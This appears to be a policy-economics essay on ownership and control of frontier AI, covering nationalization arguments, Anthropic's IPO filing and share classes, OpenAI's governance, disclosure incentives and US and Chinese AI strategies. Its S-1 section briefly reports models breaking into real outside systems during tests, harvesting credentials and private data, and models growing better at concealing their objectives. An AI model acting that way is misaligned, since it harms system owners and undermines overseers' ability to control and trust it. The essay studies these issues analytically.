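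Competition can correct some of this. If buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a private owner loses money by letting quality fall. AI customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly judge whether it might help someone make a weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers.

Hart and colleagues prefer private suppliers for weapons, because innovation is very important and a contract can specify performance. They want the armed forces to stay public, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could demand a huge payment in an emergency. The government might also have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private owner, whereas it can dismiss a suspect general at once. An AI that does a defined job is like a weapon, since a contract can specify its performance. The argument for public control is much stronger for an AI that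 runs military operations, because it is more like an army.

The basic model assumes a government that serves the public. But a corrupt politician may privatise too much, because a private contract is worth a larger bribe, while one who wants to reward public-sector unions may privatise too little. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes public managers' weak incentives to soft budgets rather than to their being easier to replace. Governments tend to cover their managers' losses and give them less control in return. If that is right, a state AI project with a fixed budget and more independence might behave more like a firm, with the same incentive to cut safety.

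### When any one party can act alone

Even owners that care only about the common good can take too many risks if there are several of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N parties, each able to take some step without the others' agreement. Each estimates the step's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one party acts is

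P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the chance that one party's error is too small to make the step look good. Suppose that V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One party acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four parties the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic party decides for everyone.

If five US companies and one Chinese developer could each release a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is 65% in this example. Merging the US companies would lower it to 29%. National control therefore helps, but some risk remains because each country still has its own developer. These figures assume that developers make errors independently, so merging would help less if they all relied on the same evidence.

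A coalition of five members deciding by majority vote would wrongly approve the step only 3% of the time. If each member had a veto, the coalition would almost never approve a step by mistake, but it would block a step with a true value of +1 58% of the time. Vetoes could therefore make a coalition slow to deploy, and just as slow to pause if development continues until everyone agrees to stop.

The same reasoning applies to secrets, since any one holder can reveal them. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all had kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed nuclear secrecy was itself dangerous.

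Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, centres its case on that concession. But the original paper suggests that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones. Past benefits are also poor evidence about irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights.

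### Arguments over nationalization

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave in the hands of a few very rich men. Ackerman finds it damning that some researchers keep building a technology they think could kill everyone. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), rejects any compensation for the owners and suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

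Seizure without payment would conflict with the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes property. The threat of seizure could also backfire because, by Shavell's reasoning, a company that expects to lose everything anyway has less to lose from an accident. In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a milder proposal, suggesting that the US consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail commercially, and develop AI as a public good, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (*Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне*, 2026). If investors expected to be paid in such a takeover, it would work like a bailout and encourage risk.

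Supporters of government control also argue that a government bears more of the harm than a company does, as in the worked example. Seth Herd's *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) adds that fewer projects mean fewer chances of a reckless deployment, and that governments are usually more patient than corporations. Herd shares Forethought's worries about concentrated power and a worse race between states, and does not settle whether these risks outweigh the benefits.

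In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that under government control, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, damaging competition, innovation and free speech. Broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the risks and spread the gains without public ownership. This argument is persuasive for ordinary products but weaker for catastrophes, because the damage would fall largely on people who never bought the product, and slower innovation might even be welcome if safety research needed time to catch up. But the theory of incomplete contracts suggests that a state monopoly could slow safety research too.

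Thierer also opposes partial ownership, which became a serious proposal in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in several of them, and one plan would have OpenAI donate shares to a public fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Shares would give the public part of the profits, but they would also give the government a financial reason to approve a risky deployment.

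Suppose the AI in the worked example has $30 billion of military value and the state can block its release. Ignoring taxes, a state with no shares would gain $30 billion from the release and expect to lose $50 billion, so it would block it. With half the shares, it would gain $55 billion, so it would allow the release. A government that wants both money and caution might therefore do better to tax AI companies' profits in general and leave the decision to a regulator whose budget does not depend on those profits.

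Concentrated power is harder to deal with. Ackerman complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet nationalization would put the technology directly under that state's control. Supporters of nationalization can reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. That reply depends on elections and courts still working once the government has an AI that could help it evade both.

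## Company filings and the pressure to reveal capability gains

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file a Form S-1, a registration statement describing its business, finances, ownership and risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares just over three weeks later. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

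Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it is a more careful source than a chief executive's essay. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that this gives Anthropic's warnings new weight. In its account, talk of catastrophe used to help the company stand out from its rivals, but a risk listed in a prospectus is a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to warn too much, because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue when it happens. A long list of dangers is therefore weak evidence of what managers expect, and specific admissions are more informative.

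### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In the section, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this worry, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the section contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public.

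Anthropic also tells investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which puts the company in the position of Shavell's nuclear plant owner.

Anthropic admits that four of its models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also warns that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a flaw in one model could affect the training of the next. Because models have become better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

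Anthropic nevertheless tells investors that it needs to automate more of this research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, identifies "closing the loop", or having AI build and train its own successors, as the core of the business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It also warns that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. On the question of reckless deployment, this is the most worrying part of the filing, because the company says it must take a step that could weaken human control.

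A week later the company filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with new warnings about the same subject, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translates in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic says that it has in the past been slow to notice that its research had sped up considerably, and that this could happen again. It expects that it may soon reach the level of AI-driven progress that its safety policy treats as a threshold, though no existing model has crossed it. It does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, and is considering changing the policy to keep people in charge. Sceptics could object that a prospectus is also advertising, and that a company about to sell shares gains from seeming close to a breakthrough, but that motive does less to explain why Anthropic would admit to missing earlier speed-ups.

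Anthropic is also less willing to slow down alone than it once was. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the company's safety policy, quotes the first version, issued in 2023 when, according to the essay, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion. That version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic now accepts outside evaluators inside the company but will adopt the rest of Amodei's pacing proposals only if the whole industry does.

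Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives it room to make sacrifices for safety, such as delaying or restricting a release. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, and its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. But this does not oblige them to delay any particular release. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It may be more cautious than it wants investors to know, or it may be getting them used to the idea that it won't be cautious.

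### Founders, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to decide. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how they work:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
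| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is vacant. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can influence a release mainly by choosing the directors.

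If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trust could replace its directors, who form a majority of the board, and the new board could stop the release. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders are the owner in the sense used here, as long as the staff support them. The founders' special share lapses if the number of them remaining stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. If the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders, who otherwise have almost no say.

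At the offering price, each founder's roughly 240 million Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. Together the seven founders had about 9% of the company's value and a majority of its general votes, so other investors cannot vote them out, whether they are cautious or reckless. Investors who dislike a costly delay can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares.

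### OpenAI's charter and its change of form

OpenAI's 2018 charter, written when it was still a nonprofit, promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met these conditions, and it has never publicly invoked the promise. The charter also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less of its research.

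In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with any further gains going to the nonprofit. A recapitalization in October 2025 replaced this arm with a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint the directors, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

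That power had already proved weak once. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board gave in and its safety-focused members lost their seats, as Fortune (2026) recounts. At the time, employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, though many also had other reasons to support Altman. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure, because they would also need the staff to stay.

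OpenAI has also filed for a stock market listing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027. A listing would put it under the same disclosure rules as Anthropic.

### A promise to give away extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to share the gains from a very large AI lead. Well before it had such a lead, a company would sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits that were large compared with the world's economic output. In the paper's illustrative formula, the company donates nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

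World output is about $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at annual profits of $120 billion. Anthropic is far below this. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, or about $7 billion of profit a year. The clause is cheap to sign because a company is unlikely ever to owe much, and signing could win it goodwill. But a company could avoid paying by reinvesting its income instead of recording a profit, and a court might struggle to collect from a company powerful enough to ignore its rulings.

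No frontier developer is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's old profit cap had a similar purpose, and the company has given it up. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. A fixed holding pays out sooner than the clause but gives away a smaller part of an enormous profit. If world output stayed at $120 trillion, the comparison would be:

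| Annual profit | Due under the windfall clause | 5% of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $50 billion |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | $150 billion |

### Why silence looks like bad news

Whether a firm keeps its lead secret depends partly on how outsiders interpret silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that good news can be very hard to hide. Suppose investors know that a company's new model is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that the company can prove the true value at no cost. If every company stayed silent, investors would value each model at 50, so any company whose model was worth more would prove it. Investors would then conclude that the remaining models were worth 25 on average, so companies with models worth more than that would speak up too. This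 process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only the companies with the worst models stayed silent.

The process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose revealing a model costs a company 15, because rivals learn from it, and investors value silent companies at 15 on average. A company with a model worth 30 would then end up with 15 whether or not it revealed the model. Companies with models worth more than 30 reveal them and the rest stay silent, which suggests that only the leaders will disclose their gains.

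An AI lead can reverse the pattern and make companies hide their best results if those results are also the most expensive to reveal. A company would hide a breakthrough worth 90 if disclosing it helped rivals enough to cost the company 80. Investors may also be unable to tell whether a silent company has a breakthrough, which gives them little reason to punish its silence. A company that does not need to raise money can ignore investors.

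US securities law limits a company's choice about whether to reveal a capability gain. It treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company selling new shares is liable for leaving out material facts that the rules require in its S-1, even if it did so by accident. At other times, it has no general duty to announce every material fact immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. A listed company could therefore keep quiet about a newly trained model, but it would risk a lawsuit if it told investors that it had nothing new.

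### Investors, customers and researchers

Fundraising sometimes follows a new model closely. Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion funding round a week after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and a $30 billion round a week after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The timing could be coincidence, because companies release models often and take longer than a week to negotiate such rounds. Investors may also have seen the models' results privately beforehand.

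Private disclosure lets a company satisfy its investors without informing anyone else. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion without having released a product. Its investors trusted the founder's record, or saw something that the public did not. Private disclosure becomes harder once a company goes public, because US rules forbid it from giving material information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential.

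In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in the same week that it confidentially filed for its listing. Axios reported the filing in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The article included previously unreleased internal data, including that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average. These figures could impress investors and also alarm governments. The article had a policy purpose too, and *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the company's call for AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

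Customers put more constant pressure on a company. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. He blames a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, though some people blame the season. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Mills, while its customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. A company in this position can hardly hide its best model for long while a rival sells a better one. But customers only need to see what the model can do, and seldom ask how the company made it.

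Researchers often want credit for their work. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers to biologists and found that employers who let them publish tended to pay less. An AI company that forbids publication may therefore have to pay more, which the leading companies can afford. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its competitive position.

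Employees who own shares have a different reason to favour disclosure. If the company is listed, insider-trading law forbids them from selling while they know material facts that the public does not, so they could be unable to sell for as long as the company keeps those facts secret. Reputation also affects recruitment. The State of AI mentions Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and described the work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

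### Reasons to hide a gain

A rival can copy part of a model's ability by training its own model on the first one's answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI tried to limit this when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It sold access to the model but hid the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals can also learn a good deal just from knowing that an approach works. Four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, with a paper explaining its method.

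Developers also withhold technical details. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Either motive could lead a company to withhold the same details, so outsiders can seldom tell which one was decisive.

Revealing a dangerous ability can attract regulation, and Nolan includes possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. Some rules also cover hidden models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so officials can learn about a danger that customers and investors don't know about.

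The strongest commercial reason to keep a model secret may be that it is worth more to the company in internal use than on sale. Chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated how much computing it needs. If keeping a model internal for three months cost $6 billion in lost sales but added two months to the company's lead, the company would come out ahead as long as each month of lead was worth more than $3 billion. A month could easily be worth more than that to a company that expects AI to build its own successors.

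### Which gains are likely to stay hidden

Abilities that customers pay for, such as writing software, are unlikely to stay hidden for more than a few months, because a company earns little from them until it shows them. A company can hide the methods behind those abilities for much longer, as well as abilities that make money or gain an advantage without customers, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software.

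Faster research is probably the easiest gain to hide and the most important for an AI lead. Outsiders see it only later, when models improve faster than expected, and even then they may attribute the improvement to more chips or better data. Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about its own speed-up, but it redacted much of METR's most informative evidence. It also says that it sometimes failed to notice the change itself, and a disclosure rule cannot make a company report gains it has not measured.

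### What a filing commits a company to

An S-1 must be accurate when investors rely on it, but it does not prevent a company from changing its plans. Anthropic could decide next year to automate its research with less human oversight, and it would only have to avoid misleading investors about the change. Its share classes are more binding because they are part of its governing documents. They determine who makes decisions, but not what the founders and trustees will decide when caution becomes expensive.

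The public purpose is also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a reckless release could sue for the damage, but could not have used Anthropic's stated purpose to stop it.

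## What national strategy documents say states would do with AI superiority

Nobody can sue a government for dropping its strategy, whereas investors can sue Anthropic if its S-1 misleads them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains President Trump's June orders on military and intelligence AI, includes a standard clause that gives nobody a right to enforce them. Strategies are still better evidence of a state's intentions than speeches, because officials plan budgets and purchases around them. Rivals also read them and may change their own plans in response.

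### Dominance, catching up and independence

The US government openly aims for dominance. Trump's introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the June 2026 memorandum, he promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which sounds a lot like a decisive strategic advantage.

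In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the US "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and promises to stop anyone else from achieving it. A state can want the best AI without wanting to run other countries. But US rivals have little reason to be reassured, because an AI strong enough to stop anyone from dominating the US would also help the US dominate them.

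The latest US technology strategy, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, sets a more modest goal for military AI. It calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in military AI. The difference may be loose drafting, or officials may doubt that anyone can keep a clear lead in a field that moves so fast. The strategy also explains that the US keeps nuclear weapons on submarines, on bombers and in silos because no single breakthrough could defeat all three. Russia spreads its weapons in the same way, and China increasingly does. If the reasoning is sound, it supports Fearon's doubt that AI would give any state a reliable disarming strike.

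In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, President Biden's first goal was also for the US to lead the world in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". His other goals were to use AI for national security with safeguards and to build international rules for it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded and replaced NSM-25. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration did so because it believed NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

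In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for the country to keep pace with the most advanced nations by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 mostly promotes the use of AI, with a target of more than 90% take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. In Sytsma's terms, the initiative addresses the deployment gap rather than the quality gap. For the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's leaders recommended "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

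None of these Chinese texts sets out a race to superintelligence, which fits Rendall and colleagues' conclusion. But the Chinese government would have good reason to keep such a race quiet, because announcing it would invite tighter controls on the chips China still needs.

Other states mostly want to avoid depending on foreign technology. Britain's January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan aims for the country to make AI as well as buy it, and the European Commission's April 2025 AI Continent Action Plan relies heavily on new computing centres in Europe. Russia's AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin signed in 2019 and revised in 2024, makes technological sovereignty a guiding principle and favours Russian products.

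Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. That promise is less generous than it sounds, because Russia builds, finances and fuels reactors abroad on terms that tie the buyer to it for decades.

### Putting AI into military and intelligence work quickly

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has the clearest statement on risk. It tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its makers intend. In the strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls for AI agents that help plan and run battles, new drone swarm tactics, and faster ways to turn intelligence into weapons. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

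The department could still test each system and refuse the bad ones, so this does not prove recklessness, but officials can tell from it which mistake their superiors would prefer them to make. The White House's Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends research on the problem. Six months later Hegseth ordered faster deployment without waiting for the results.

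Trump's June memorandum calls for both speed and caution. It tells agencies to make frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay", and to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to staff. It also requires testing, holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties, and prioritizes research on making AI reliable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious and custodial attitude in the memorandum, and in an executive order Trump signed a few days earlier, than in his first months back in office, when companies faced fairly few restrictions. But the memorandum looks less cautious than NSM-25. Biden had ordered a public framework that would list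 prohibited uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones, and Trump rescinded both NSM-25 and its "associated guidance".

The memorandum also gives the government the final say over AI systems on which the armed forces depend. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade these systems, or materially change them without the government's approval. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the memorandum is "all about trust". The government understandably does not want a supplier to switch off its AI during a war. But if Anthropic or OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in a model that the military was already using, it could not withdraw the model on its own authority. The state would control the model for these uses, and one fewer party could correct the state's errors.

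China's texts describe similar military uses. The 2017 plan calls for AI to support commanders' decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and to monitor public security at home. The party's recommendations for the five-year plan call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces. No published Chinese text contains as plain an instruction to officers to put speed before alignment as Hegseth's strategy does, but China's armed forces publish much less about their plans, so the lack of such a text is only weak evidence that their priorities differ.

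Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposes a digital "targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons and use AI to help speed up decisions. The EU has the strictest rules on civilian AI of these governments, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves military AI to its member states. Russia's AI strategy is mainly about the economy and public services.

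### What a state would keep from its rivals

The US would protect its AI lead first by restricting access to chips. Under the Action Plan, it would explore using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of hostile countries, and would extend export controls from chip-making machines to their components. Allies would have to adopt similar controls. If they sold rivals what the US had refused to sell, the US could impose tariffs on them or restrict their use of American technology. The August strategy adds limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

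Biden's memorandum treated a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, as something foreign spies would try to steal. Trump's memorandum offers willing companies help with vetting staff, securing data centres and preventing distillation. This help would also bring the security agencies closer to the laboratories, and a company that welcomed it might later find it harder to say no to them.

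Governments could also keep AI capabilities secret. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may see the results, but the public has no right to. If the agency found a sudden jump in ability, only a few officials and the model's developer might know about it.

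The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, might one day produce such capabilities inside the government. The order directs the Department of Energy to train AI on federal scientific data and use it to speed up research, and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Much of that research is civilian, but the June memorandum also directs the department to use the mission for national security. A state whose own AI accelerated its weapons research would have the same reason as a company to use the model internally and say little about it.

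US secrecy and controls have limits. In the August strategy, officials want to reduce excessive classification because it keeps useful experts out. The Action Plan favours open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". A rival with something to trade can evidently also get some controls relaxed. MeriTalk reports that after a 2025 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms.

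China's public texts focus more on doing without foreign technology than on withholding its own, as one would expect from a country that is behind in chips. Its official support for open models is weak evidence of what it would do with a large lead, because publishing its models would then give away much more.

### Two ways to share AI and gain influence

The US wants to sell its AI as a package, or "full stack", of chips, models, software, applications and standards, which the Action Plan offers to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, groups of companies propose these packages, and the government can help buyers with loans, loan guarantees and insurance. Three days after the White House released its plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action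 Plan that supports open-source AI and promises developing countries help with infrastructure and training. Alongside the plan, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

| | American full stack | Chinese open models and capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A complete system from US suppliers | Models to download, plus training and help with infrastructure |
| Who pays | The buyer, often with US finance | The models are usually free, but the recipient needs computers to run them |
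| Main conditions | US security requirements and export law | The model's licence, and whatever each aid agreement requires |
| What the supplier can later withdraw | Chips, updates and hosted services | Future models and aid, but not copies already downloaded |

A hospital system in Kenya, for example, would probably get better AI from the American package, along with technical support, but it could lose the service if relations with Washington worsened. It could keep using a downloaded Chinese model after a dispute with Beijing, but would have to find its own chips and engineers.

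The American offer therefore gives the supplier more control over the recipient. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the plan would make partners dependent on US technology, and an Atlantic Council commentary calls it "all sticks, few carrots" for other countries. Supporters do little to dispute this aim. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, which backs Trump's agenda, says it wants to make US AI "the global default".

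The National Security Strategy also openly uses bargaining power, offering countries better access to technology if they take on more of their region's defence and match US export controls. In the Western Hemisphere, it calls for agreements with the countries that depend most on the US to be "sole-source contracts for our companies". That passage covers business in general, but a country that accepted such terms for AI could not turn to a rival supplier.

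China also builds influence by releasing its AI models openly. Engineers who learn on Chinese models tend to build their products around them, and may later choose Chinese chips and cloud services. According to the New Lines Institute, China wants developing countries to see it as a reliable partner that will not leave them behind. That goodwill could help China when governments vote on technical standards. Chinese models also carry Chinese censorship on some subjects unless the user removes it.

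Judging by the texts alone, China's offer lets the recipient keep what it receives for longer, while the American offer probably gives it more capability. Neither includes a benefit-sharing formula that fixes what each party contributes and receives. Both governments also have a commercial motive to share, which could disappear if their lead grew. A country with a small lead gains from spreading its products before its rival's become established. A country far ahead would have less to fear from that rival, and might charge more or keep its best models at home.

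NSM-25 made "equitable access to AI's benefits" an aim of US foreign policy and told the Pentagon to study developing AI jointly with selected allies. The memorandum that replaced it sets only one task concerning allies, which is to develop a strategy for working with them against foreign AI threats, including by sharing US intelligence findings. The August strategy still promises technical cooperation with partner countries, though it describes them as a way to multiply American strength.

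The Action Plan proposes retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the National Security Strategy says prosperity at home should be "widely shared". Neither document gives the public a fixed share of AI profits.

### When a state would slow down

The American texts contain no condition that would oblige the country to slow down. In the August strategy, officials recognise that AGI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats" and that the US must be able to withstand such a change, but they write that this "cannot mean halting technological progress". They argue that the US should protect itself by leading, so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not catch it by surprise. A state that reasons this way has no obvious stopping point, because it treats greater danger as a reason to go faster.

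Under the same strategy, however, officials support "cooperative mutual restraint" where it would deny rivals an advantage and save American resources. They cite the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, and they want regular assessments of where else restraint would serve US interests. AI is not among their examples, but the text does not exclude it. RAND's model implies that US policy could change, without any change in its principles, if officials assessed AGI as very dangerous.

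Under the executive order of 2 June, a developer may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that Trump rejected that draft on 21 May, hours before he was to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump explained that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

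If a developer with a six-month lead stopped all work during the review, it would lose a sixth of its lead in 30 days and half in 90. In practice it would keep working on its next model, so the review would mainly delay sales. Meanwhile, the government would have a powerful hacking tool a month before almost anyone else. The order allows for limits on how agencies use the model, but the details depend on the framework agencies negotiate with companies. The review could therefore help defenders fix their software first, or give the security state a small AI lead.

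In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force will consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated aim is American leadership, but Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests Trump sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. The announcement leaves unclear whether the force could stop a dangerous release.

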